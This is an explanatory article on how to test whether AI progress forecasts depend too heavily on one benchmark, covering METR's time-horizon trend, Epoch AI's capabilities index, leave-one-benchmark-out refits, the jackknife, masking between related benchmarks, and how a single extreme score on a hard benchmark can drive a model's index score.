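# Robustness checks for AI forecasts that depend on a single benchmark result

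## How a forecast comes to depend on one benchmark

Analysts usually forecast AI progress by fitting a trend to AI models' past scores on a set of test tasks and extending it to a future date. Often all the scores come from one benchmark, and sometimes one new model accounts for most of the difference between this quarter's forecast and the last. In a robustness check, the analyst deliberately changes the evidence or the method, such as by dropping or rescoring a result, fitting another curve or bringing in other data, and records how far the forecast moves.

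One widely shared forecast comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated that by about mid-2029 AI systems would complete, half of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person a month. They got there in five steps:

1. Task results. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, ranging from one-second questions to jobs of 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and each AI model then attempted every task about eight times.
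2. A score. For each model they fitted a curve of success against human working time and read off the task length at which success falls to 50%. GPT-2, from 2019, came out at two seconds and o3, from April 2025, at 110 minutes.
3. A trend. On a logarithmic scale the scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against release date. They double every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.
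4. An extrapolation. They extended the line until it reached 167 hours. From o3's 110 minutes that is a factor of 91, or six and a half doublings, or about 3.7 years, so counting from o3's release would give the end of 2028. The published estimate is some six months later because o3 stood above the fitted line, and Kwa and colleagues extended the line rather than the last point.
5. A target level. 167 hours is a month of working time. They chose it partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month would also surpass humans at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. It is also roughly when new employees start to be useful. Kwa and colleagues add that their forecast concerns software tasks only, which is a good deal less than Ngo had in mind.

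The published 80% interval is about two years wide, but it covers only noise in the tasks, runs, human times and choice of models, plus some fitting choices. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to two things outside the interval: the trend may change, and the tasks may not resemble real work. The survey *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that extrapolation assumes continuity, which a close fit to past data doesn't guarantee. METR's trend line has an R² of 0.98, yet *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a competing hypothesis. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) ties growth in the score to growth in training compute, the computation used to make a model. Under OpenAI's own compute projection, its forecast date for models completing one-month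 tasks at 80% reliability is seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests.

### The terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of real problems from open-source code repositories such as django, and a model earns credit when its fix passes automatic tests. An *indicator* is any measured quantity that serves as evidence of AI progress, such as a benchmark score, revenue or usage. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that daily coding-agent use by the company's median researcher reached $2,400 at list prices in October 2026.

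METR scores a model by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's 50% horizon at about four minutes in its reanalysis, so GPT-4 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a software engineer four minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do every office task that takes a person two hours.

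A benchmark is *saturated* when leading models score so high that their scores no longer show which model is better. If the best model answers 96% of a 400-question test correctly and the fifth-best answers 94%, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points, so the two-point lead is weak evidence that the first model is better.

A *composite index* gives each model one capability score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch set the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI, whose scores are not comparable with the public ones.

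### Three kinds of dependence

A forecast can depend on a benchmark's whole series of results. The mid-2029 forecast depends entirely on METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the horizon in much the same way in its original model to predict the arrival of an "automated coder", which exists once the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Any quirk in METR's choice of tasks directly affects such forecasts. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, and according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks the suite contains.

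The dependence is harder to spot in a composite index. The ECI draws on many benchmarks, but Epoch AI gives more weight to the most informative ones and requires only four results per model. A score near 0% or 100% provides hardly any information, because models with a wide range of abilities get almost the same score. For example, a new leading model might have only four results, with scores of 97%, 98% and 96% on three older tests and 40% on a very hard one. The three high scores establish that the model is above a certain level, but the estimate of how far above depends almost entirely on the 40%. A forecast that extrapolates the index from that model in effect relies on a single test.

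A forecast can also depend on the latest model's score. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which had led two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks this one score did a lot to create the impression of accelerating progress. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit on its ability, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. The ends of the interval are 3.7 doublings apart, so at 207 days per doubling, a forecast that starts from this score has a spread of about two years.

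A change to a benchmark and results from new models can shift a forecast at the same time. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included a switch to METR's enlarged suite and data from newly evaluated models such as Opus 4.6. Rerunning the forecast once with the old suite and once without the new models would show how much each change contributed.

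A forecast can also depend on one reading of an indicator that is not a benchmark. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised a forecast they had made less than three months earlier. They now thought that AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and they named the METR report as the biggest source of the change.

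### Robust, valid, accurate

A forecast is *robust* if its conclusion still holds after reasonable changes to the data and the method. A benchmark is *valid* for a forecast if it measures what the forecast is about. A forecast is *accurate* if it comes true. One of these properties can hold without the others, but people confuse them, perhaps because a forecast that passes many checks feels more likely to come true.

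Validity is the hardest property to establish by reanalyzing the same scores. Kwa and colleagues had two groups of people attempt some of METR's own software fixes and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. AI performance matched the contractors' times better. So a "one-month task" on METR's scale would take a capable newcomer a month, but it may take someone who knows the project only a few days. Changing the curve or the weighting would not reveal this difference. Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, largely because its tasks are so unlike real work. They are scored automatically, involve no other agents, and carry little penalty for mistakes.

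OpenAI's estimates now provide some evidence from real work. In October 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If those tasks behaved like METR's, a model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed on well over half of them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, infers from such data that the benchmark-based forecasts badly overstate what AI can do. This seems to me a strong objection to the level of capability they claim, because it rests on measurements of real work, which the benchmark lacks, though OpenAI's figures are themselves estimates. The evidence on growth is more mixed. The success rates had been 23% and 13% in March, so they at least doubled in seven months, but Naam calculates that the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than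 extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Models seem weaker still at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

METR's long-run trend supplies an example of a robust forecast that was wrong. Kwa and colleagues found that the slope hardly moved when they changed the weighting of tasks or the type of regression, and the line already spanned six years. With Claude Opus 4.5 in the lead at about five hours, the same trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, as the forecaster behind *I underestimated AI capabilities again* worked out. On that path a 12-hour horizon was due around August. Opus 4.6 arrived at roughly 12 hours in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5.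 The forecaster had even raised the median guess to 24 hours, in case the recent pace was faster, and still judged it too low. One score with so wide an interval would not overturn the trend alone, but METR's enlarged suite also showed faster growth since 2024. The checks missed this because they perturbed past data, much of it from before the change of pace. (There was a warning sign: o3 lay significantly above the line.)

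The same paper contained the fragile forecast that proved right. Kwa and colleagues noticed a faster trend among the 2024 and 2025 models alone, but had low confidence in it because it rested on seven frontier models. Dropping one or two could have changed the estimate a great deal. *METR time horizons now 10x year* counts six data points behind the original suggestion of a doubling every three to five months, calls that suggestion "pretty speculative", and reports that METR's 2026 update confirmed the speed-up. The tenfold yearly growth in the post's title is equivalent to a doubling every 3.6 months, which is within the suggested range. The confirmation is not fully independent, because METR produced it with an overlapping set of tasks. The faster trend also gives even odds of a one-month horizon in 2027, and that forecast remains open.

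### Why forecasters still rely on few benchmarks

Forecasters usually can't avoid depending on a single benchmark by adding others, because few benchmarks stay useful for long enough. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and rated 29 of them highly saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected noise, so it also counts some benchmarks on which the leading models cluster at a low score, and 29 is probably an overestimate of how many are saturated in the strict sense. Even so, a forecaster who wants a five-year series has few benchmarks to choose from. Developers replace a saturated test with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones, and as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's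 Misreading It* explains, this makes it impossible to draw a long trend line.

METR got around the problem by putting tests of very different difficulty on one scale of human working time. It had to write 66 very short tasks to measure models from before 2023. The common scale is a large part of the series' appeal, and the AI Futures Project has called the series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted by Witkin).

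Hard tests also take a lot of time and resources to build and run. The original METR study used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For the enlarged suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. Evaluating each new model then typically takes at least one to two weeks. For tests of AI research itself, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) adds two obstacles: the most consequential work happens inside companies, where outsiders can't see it, and realistic experiments need a lot of computing hardware.

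METR's own series shows how quickly this work can stop being useful. METR published the first horizons in March 2025 and the enlarged suite in January 2026. On 8 May 2026, about 14 months after the first horizons and little more than three months after the enlarged suite, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By August, Epoch AI was calling the measure saturated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

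Meanwhile, forecasters kept extending the old trend line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, follows METR's rule and omits every model with a horizon above 16 hours. It then extends the fitted trend to 2,000 hours, a working year, which is 125 times the longest horizon the rule allows. The paper describes the result as an extrapolation that holds only if the trend continues.

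## Leaving out one benchmark at a time

A forecaster can measure how much a forecast depends on a benchmark by removing the benchmark, redoing the forecast and comparing the results. A *leave-one-benchmark-out refit* does this for each benchmark in turn. It works only for forecasts that draw on several benchmarks, such as an extrapolation of the ECI. If a forecast uses only METR's time horizon, removing that benchmark leaves no data to refit, so the forecaster can only remove tasks or models.

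The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the forecast quantity. Before looking at any results, choose the number to track, preferably a date or a count of years. Index points are a poor choice, because a refit can change how much a point is worth.
2. Remove one benchmark. Delete its scores for every model.
3. Refit the whole model. Estimate everything again from the remaining scores. If the trend line runs only through models that led the field at release, pick those models again too, since a different model may now come out ahead.
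4. Record the new forecast. Its distance from the original forecast is the influence of the removed benchmark.
5. Repeat. Put the benchmark back and remove the next one.
6. Report the range of forecasts and the most influential benchmark. Readers who know which benchmark it is can judge for themselves whether it deserves so much weight.

### A worked example

Suppose that on five invented benchmarks, leading models gain 10, 11, 9, 10 and 35 points a year. A forecaster averages these to 15 points a year and asks how long the next 30 points will take. The answer is two years. The refits look like this:

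| Benchmark removed | Its yearly gain | Mean of the rest | Years to gain 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15 | 2.0 |
| First | 10 | 16.25 | 1.85 |
| Second | 11 | 16 | 1.88 |
| Third | 9 | 16.5 | 1.82 |
| Fourth | 10 | 16.25 | 1.85 |
| Fifth | 35 | 10 | 3.0 |

Removing any one of the first four benchmarks brings the date forward by about two months, while removing the fifth delays it by a year. The forecaster should therefore report a range of 1.8 to 3 years and say that the upper end comes entirely from dropping the fifth benchmark.

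The refit shows which benchmark to investigate, but it doesn't establish that three years is the right answer. If the forecast is about software engineering and only the fifth benchmark tests it, then 35 points a year may be the best of the five numbers, and at that rate the next 30 points would take ten months.

Using the median instead of the mean wouldn't settle whether the forecast is robust, because the median would be the same whether the fifth benchmark showed a gain of 35 points or 350. That is an advantage only if the fifth result is misleading. The median gain is 10 points and stays between 10 and 10.5 whichever benchmark the forecaster removes, so a three-year forecast looks almost perfectly robust whether or not the fifth result is misleading.

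### The jackknife

Statisticians have a standard way of turning leave-one-out results into a measure of uncertainty. Let n be the number of benchmarks, θ₍ᵢ₎ the estimate without benchmark i, and θ̄ the average of these n estimates. The *jackknife* standard error is

SE = √[ (n − 1)/n × Σ (θ₍ᵢ₎ − θ̄)² ]

The jackknife multiplies the sum of squared deviations by (n − 1)/n, a much larger factor than the 1/(n − 1) used for an ordinary variance. The larger factor is needed because any two leave-one-out estimates share nearly all their data and so lie close together.

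In the example, the five means differ from their average of 15 by 1.25, 1, 1.5, 1.25 and −5. The squares add up to 31.4, four-fifths of that is 25.1, and the square root is about 5. The estimated gain is therefore 15 points a year with a standard error of 5. *The Jackknife*, a section of an online textbook, proves that for a simple mean this equals the usual standard error. The jackknife is more useful for quantities whose standard error has no convenient formula, such as the date at which a refitted index reaches some level.

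The British statistician Maurice Quenouille devised the method in 1949 to reduce bias. In 1958 the American John Tukey proposed using it for standard errors and named it the jackknife, after the pocketknife, because it is a rough tool with many uses. Quenouille's correction also applies to forecast dates, where it removes the bias that comes from dividing by a noisy average. It does not address whether the fifth benchmark is typical. The five leave-one-out forecasts in the table average 2.08 years, against 2 years for the full data. The correction multiplies this difference by n − 1 and subtracts the result from the full-data forecast, which gives 1.7 years, further from the three-year result.

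With so few benchmarks, the standard error is a crude summary, and the table of individual refits is more informative. The standard error gives a range of 10 to 20 points a year, but four benchmarks are near 10 and one is at 35, with none in between. A conventional 95% interval runs from 1 to 29 points a year, which implies forecasts of anywhere from one to 27 years. The formula also treats benchmarks as independent random draws from a larger pool, and nobody chooses benchmarks that way. For medians, it is unreliable even when the draws are random.

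### Masking, and why families should go together

Adding a sixth benchmark, also with a gain of 35 points a year, raises the mean to 18.3 and shortens the forecast to 1.6 years. Removing either of the two fast benchmarks lowers the mean only to 15, because the other is still in the average. Removing both lowers it to 10. The one-at-a-time refits now range from 1.5 to 2 years, so none of them gives the three-year forecast. The jackknife standard error barely changes, from 5.0 to 5.3.

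Statisticians call this *masking*, meaning that each of two unusual observations hides the other's influence. A forecaster who removed one benchmark at a time would conclude that adding the sixth had made the forecast more robust.

Sometimes that conclusion is right. If separate teams wrote the two fast benchmarks and tested different skills, the second is real evidence that the first was not a fluke. But if both use the same kind of task and the same scoring, the forecaster has counted one result twice. The extreme case is a single benchmark split in two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method on which Epoch AI built the ECI, that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty essentially doubles its weight in their index. Splitting the fifth benchmark in the example this way would produce exactly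 the six-benchmark case. The mean would rise from 15 to 18.3 without any new information, and each half would appear to have less influence than the whole.

The analyst should also remove whole families of related benchmarks, meaning those that share tasks, a design, a developer or a narrow skill. Trying every combination is no substitute. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the current ECI, which makes 820 pairs and 10,660 triples. A computer could test them all, since the fit used by Ho and colleagues takes a few seconds at most, but with thousands of combinations, some will change the forecast a lot for no meaningful reason.

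Deciding which benchmarks belong to the same family takes judgment. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different benchmarks rank the same models and finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Because the difference is small, a label such as "mathematics" or "coding" is only a rough guide to which results are redundant. Different versions of one test are easier to group. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has two versions, and according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, only the newer version's score counts when a model has scores on both. For less obvious cases, the analyst can choose two plausible groupings before seeing any results and run the check with each.

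### Why removing a benchmark moves everything in a composite index

In a plain average, deleting one benchmark leaves the other gains as they were. A composite index is different, because the fit estimates all its parts together. Ho and colleagues assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) )

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 12%. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly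 all of them.

The fit estimates capability, difficulty and slope, which can't be observed directly, by finding the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because four-fifths of the scores were missing, the fit had to compare many models indirectly, through chains of other models and benchmarks.

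A small invented case shows what happens when a link in such a chain goes missing. Suppose all slopes are 1. An old model scores 50% on benchmark P, and a model released three years later scores 50% on a harder benchmark, Q. Neither took the other's test. Each model's capability equals the difficulty of its own benchmark, so three years of progress equals the difference in difficulty between Q and P. The fit has two routes to that difference:

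- Some models took both P and Q, and their scores put Q two units above P.
- Other models took a third benchmark, R, together with either P or Q. Their scores put R one unit above P, and Q two units above R, which makes three units in total.

If the fit gives both routes equal weight, the gap is 2.5 units and capability grows by 0.83 units a year. Without R, only the direct route remains, so the gap is 2 units and growth is 0.67 units a year. Removing R therefore cuts the growth rate by a fifth, even though neither the old model nor the new one has a score on R. An analyst who deleted R's scores but kept the other estimates fixed would have found no effect, which is why the third step of the procedure requires a complete refit. Epoch AI warns that adding benchmarks to the index can likewise slightly change the scores of models whose own data are the same as before.

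The ECI requires at least four benchmark results per model, so removing a benchmark also removes any model that had only four results if one of them came from that benchmark. The forecast then changes because of both the missing benchmark and the missing models. The analyst can separate these effects by refitting twice, once with the four-result rule and once with the original list of models. Ho and colleagues tried different minimums and got similar capability estimates overall, but a lower minimum produced more models with implausibly high or low scores.

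Removing a benchmark can also change the measurement scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale with an *anchor*, an older commonsense test called WinoGrande, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. If the analyst removes the anchor, they have to choose another, and a target such as "4.4 units" no longer means the same thing. A target that compares models avoids this problem. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, and leading models gain 0.55 units a year, so another advance of that size takes 1.9 years. Changing the unit multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so the result is still 1.9 years.

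### The tests by Ho and colleagues

The growth rate of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) comes from a line fitted to the models that led the field when they were new. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on their choice of benchmarks.

In principle, the anchor benchmark sets only the zero point and unit of the scale. Replacing WinoGrande with other benchmarks as the anchor changed the estimated capabilities and difficulties very little. This is reassuring about the fitting procedure, but it reveals little about how much the estimates depend on any one benchmark, because every benchmark stays in the data.

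The second test is closer to a leave-one-out refit. They refitted the index 100 times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks, and recorded the growth rate. The median was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. That range is about as wide as the statistical interval around the original trend, which doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks. That choice therefore adds roughly as much uncertainty as the scatter of the models around the line.

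The effect on forecast dates is moderate. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a gain of 1.65 units over the three years to October 2028. At 0.64 units a year, the same gain would arrive around May 2028, and at 0.43, around August 2029. The effect on forecast abilities is much larger. Ho and colleagues also fitted an exponential formula that converts their scale into METR's time horizon, so small differences in capability become large differences in task length. If the formula stayed the same, the horizon after three years would be about ten times as long at the faster rate as at the slower one.

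Ho and colleagues don't state what fraction of the benchmarks they dropped each time, which makes the range hard to interpret, since dropping more of them would widen it. The range also doesn't show which benchmarks are behind the extreme results. Anyone with the 100 runs could look for them by comparing, for each benchmark, the average growth rate in runs that included it with the average in runs that left it out.

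Their third test addressed gaming, since the index could overstate capability if companies trained their models with a well-known benchmark in mind or published only flattering scores. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight AI companies had published a score on it. To keep the difficulty comparable, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, of which 9 were optimized-for and 10 were not. They fitted capabilities separately on each group, using one benchmark at a time as a shared anchor.

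Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year, that is more than a fifth of a year's progress (about two and a half months), although they call it a sixth. They then split the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance would produce a gap this large. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 depending on the anchor, so the gap is not statistically significant.

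With 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a real effect of this size. Publishing a score on a benchmark is also only weak evidence of optimising for it. For a forecast, the more serious limitation is that the test measures a difference in level. If gaming had inflated every model's capability by 0.12 units, the growth rate would be the same. Gaming would distort the trend only if newer models gained more from it than older ones, which an average over all models cannot show.

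The rest of the appendix covers choices other than which benchmarks to include. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-curve. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the growth rate to 0.42 units a year, just below the range from the random subsets. The trend's starting date can therefore affect the growth rate as much as an unlucky draw of benchmarks.

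These results come from an earlier version of the index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current ECI as a Bayesian model based on item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. The formula has the same components, but the benchmarks and the fitting method have changed, so the range of 0.43 to 0.64 doesn't directly apply to today's ECI. Anthropic has run its own benchmark ablations on the AECI.

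### When one benchmark matters more than the rest

Testing random subsets of benchmarks averages over many removals. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) instead removed specific benchmarks one at a time in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, and the effect depended heavily on which one they removed.

The study examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The data covered nine benchmarks, 54 models and 29,923 attempts at tasks. Each attempt used one of 13 *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. The same model can do well with one scaffold and badly with another.

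Hardy and colleagues wanted to know how reliably such a leaderboard ranks the models themselves. They define reliability as

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

A reliability of 0.75 means that the signal is three times as large as the noise. The signal is the part of the differences between models that would persist with other tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds, and the noise is whatever would change the ranking. The projected reliability is about 0.75 when an evaluator spreads a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, but only 0.44 when all the tasks come from one benchmark.

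Hardy and colleagues then removed each benchmark in turn and refitted the full model. Most removals changed little, but removing CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the computational results of published research, reduced reliability the most. It also lowered the signal-to-noise ratio below the range of 2 to 3 that laboratory scientists use as a minimum for detecting a substance. A ratio of 2 corresponds to a reliability of two-thirds. Hardy and colleagues use this range only as a point of reference because nobody has calibrated it for AI benchmarks.

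A benchmark's size would have been a poor guide to its influence. CORE-Bench Hard has only 45 tasks. Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, has 300, yet its reliability for ranking models is 0.148, and an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. CORE-Bench Hard is influential because it separates strong models from weak ones unusually well and because 56 combinations of model and scaffold have taken it, more than for any other benchmark in the set. By removing one combination of benchmark and scaffold at a time, Hardy and colleagues traced the effect more specifically to CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for CORE-Bench Hard.

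Removing a model had much less effect than removing a benchmark. Differences between models accounted for about 3.3% of all variation in the results, and this figure stayed between 2.8% and 3.6% whichever of the 54 models was left out. An analyst with limited time should therefore start by leaving out benchmarks. The leave-one-out analyses took 57 hours on an Apple M1 Max chip, because a Bayesian refit is much slower than the least-squares fit that Ho and colleagues used.

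The study concerns rankings, so it provides no evidence that dropping CORE-Bench Hard would change a forecast date. It does show that removing a benchmark can make an estimate less certain without moving it. A forecaster should therefore record both the central forecast and its interval after each refit. If the date stays at 2029 but the interval doubles in width, the removed benchmark was supplying much of the information, so the stable date does not show that the forecast can do without it.

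### Predicting a missing benchmark from the others

Researchers also use "leave-one-benchmark-out" to mean *held-out-benchmark prediction*, in which they hide the scores on one benchmark and try to predict them from the others. This measures how well the other benchmarks can substitute for the hidden one, whereas a refit without that benchmark measures how much the forecast changes.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used this method to examine four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. One of them, GDPval, rates the quality of professional work products, and another, τ³-Banking, consists of banking procedures. Zhu took a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and found 96 model configurations with scores on all four economic benchmarks and eight others. (One model at two reasoning settings counts as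 two configurations.)

For each economic benchmark, Zhu set its scores aside and summarised the other eleven in two ways, as an average score and as three factors (weighted combinations of scores that capture different patterns of strength). Zhu then fitted a regression on four-fifths of the configurations, predicted the target benchmark's scores for the remaining fifth, and rotated the groups until every configuration had a prediction. Because the regression learned from other configurations' scores on the target benchmark, the exercise tests whether a model's score can be predicted from its scores on other benchmarks. It can't show whether anyone could predict results on a benchmark on which no model has been tested.

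The single average explained 77% of the variation in the economic scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, about a sixth, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The improvement was clear for three of the four benchmarks, but the interval included zero for τ²-Bench, a test of tool use in conversations.

The three factors improved Zhu's predictions with the two linear regression methods but worsened them with two methods based on decision trees. The linear methods were also more accurate, so their results deserve more weight, though 96 configurations are not many for the tree methods to learn from. The factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. So one index misses some real structure, which isn't specific to economic tasks. In a separate statistical test, Zhu found no distinct economic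 factor.

The 77% may overstate how well the average predicts a hidden benchmark, because related benchmarks stayed in the data. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench Hard was still among the eleven predictors. τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking likewise helped to predict each other. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks together would be a sharper test, but did not run it. The case for removing whole families of benchmarks therefore applies to tests of prediction as much as to refits.

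Hardy and colleagues made a similar comparison with four benchmarks from outside their nine. The rankings from their statistical model agreed better with the outside results than a plain average of scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. But each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and they could not statistically rule out chance as the reason for the advantage on any of the four. Two of the outside benchmarks were also closely related to benchmarks among the nine. SWE-bench Verified is the full version of one, and τ²-bench is the successor to another.

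Removing a benchmark can change a forecast even when the other benchmarks predict its scores well. Suppose that in the example with five benchmarks, every model's score on the fifth were exactly 3.5 times its score on the first. The first benchmark would then predict the fifth perfectly, yet removing the fifth would still delay the forecast from two years to three. Conversely, removing a badly predicted benchmark may leave the growth rate almost unchanged, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a trend. Ho and colleagues found such errors on GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a picture was taken. Their index predicts GeoBench scores poorly, with Google's Gemini models doing better than predicted and several of Anthropic's Claude models doing worse.

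Zhu cites a case from a companion paper that uses benchmark scores to build a price index for AI services. Removing the benchmarks that Zhu suspected of contamination (models may have seen the questions in training) barely changed the ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But it moved the price index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6 every year. A forecaster who checked only the ranking would have thought those benchmarks made no difference.

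## A single extreme score on a very hard benchmark

A new model's place on a composite index can depend almost entirely on its score on a single hard benchmark, as in the earlier example of a model with three near-perfect scores and one of 40%. The weight of that score depends on how the analyst fits the index.

### Where the information about a new model comes from

Suppose a new model scores 98% on four benchmarks and 30% on a fifth. Assume that scores follow the S-curve that Ho and colleagues use, that all five benchmarks have the same slope α and number of questions n, and that the analyst already knows each one's difficulty. Only the model's capability is unknown.

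Two things determine how much a score reveals about capability. One is sensitivity. If capability rises slightly, the expected score p rises at a rate of α·p(1 − p), which is more than ten times as fast at 30% as at 98%. The other is noise. If the model answers each question correctly with probability p, the variance of its score is p(1 − p)/n. The *information* in the score is the squared sensitivity divided by the variance:

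I = [α·p(1 − p)]² ÷ [p(1 − p)/n] = n·α²·p(1 − p)

With n and α equal, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), and the hard benchmark supplies 73% of it. Many analysts instead fit an index by least squares, choosing the capability that minimises the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. This method treats every score as equally noisy, so it weights each benchmark only by its squared sensitivity, which raises the hard benchmark's share to 97%.

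| Method | One benchmark at 98% | All four at 98% | The one at 30% | Share of the one at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial noise, weight p(1 − p) | 0.0196 | 0.0784 | 0.21 | 73% |
| Least squares, weight [p(1 − p)]² | 0.0004 | 0.0015 | 0.0441 | 97% |

Ho and colleagues use least squares with a small penalty on extreme values, so the share for this model in their index would be close to 97%. The current ECI is Bayesian, and its share depends on how much noise it assumes.

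The two methods differ even more when the hard benchmark is small. If it has 43 problems and the others have 400 questions each, its share drops to 22% under binomial noise but stays at 97% under least squares. The binomial figure is probably too low, because it accounts only for sampling error. Errors from wrong answer keys and leaked questions don't average out over 400 questions, and at a score of 98% they can easily be as large as the two points left below a perfect score.

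If the model had scored 40% on the hard benchmark instead of 30%, the least-squares estimate of its capability would be about 0.43 units higher with a slope of 1. Since leading models gain 0.55 units a year on the scale of Ho and colleagues, those ten points are worth about nine months of progress. (With a slope of 2, they would be worth half as much.)

In practice, the analyst doesn't know how difficult a new, very hard benchmark is. Ho and colleagues think their index somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the hardest tests, because few models have done well on them and most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. For example, if an older model solves one problem out of 50, the formula places the benchmark 3.9 units above that model, but if it solves two, the benchmark is only 3.2 units above. One more solved problem thus lowers the estimate by 0.7 units, which is more than a year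 of progress.

This error also affects the index score of the first model to reach 30%, because the model's capability is estimated from the benchmark's difficulty. Once several later models have scored in the middle range, the difficulty estimate becomes more reliable, and the first model's index score may fall even though its benchmark results are the same.

### Few problems, and the pick of many scores

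Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has 43 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. For a model with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/43), or 7.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 35% to 65%. With a slope of 1, one standard error corresponds to more than six months of progress on Ho and colleagues' scale. Epoch AI normally excludes the two problems it has made public from the scores it reports, which raises the standard error to 7.8 points.

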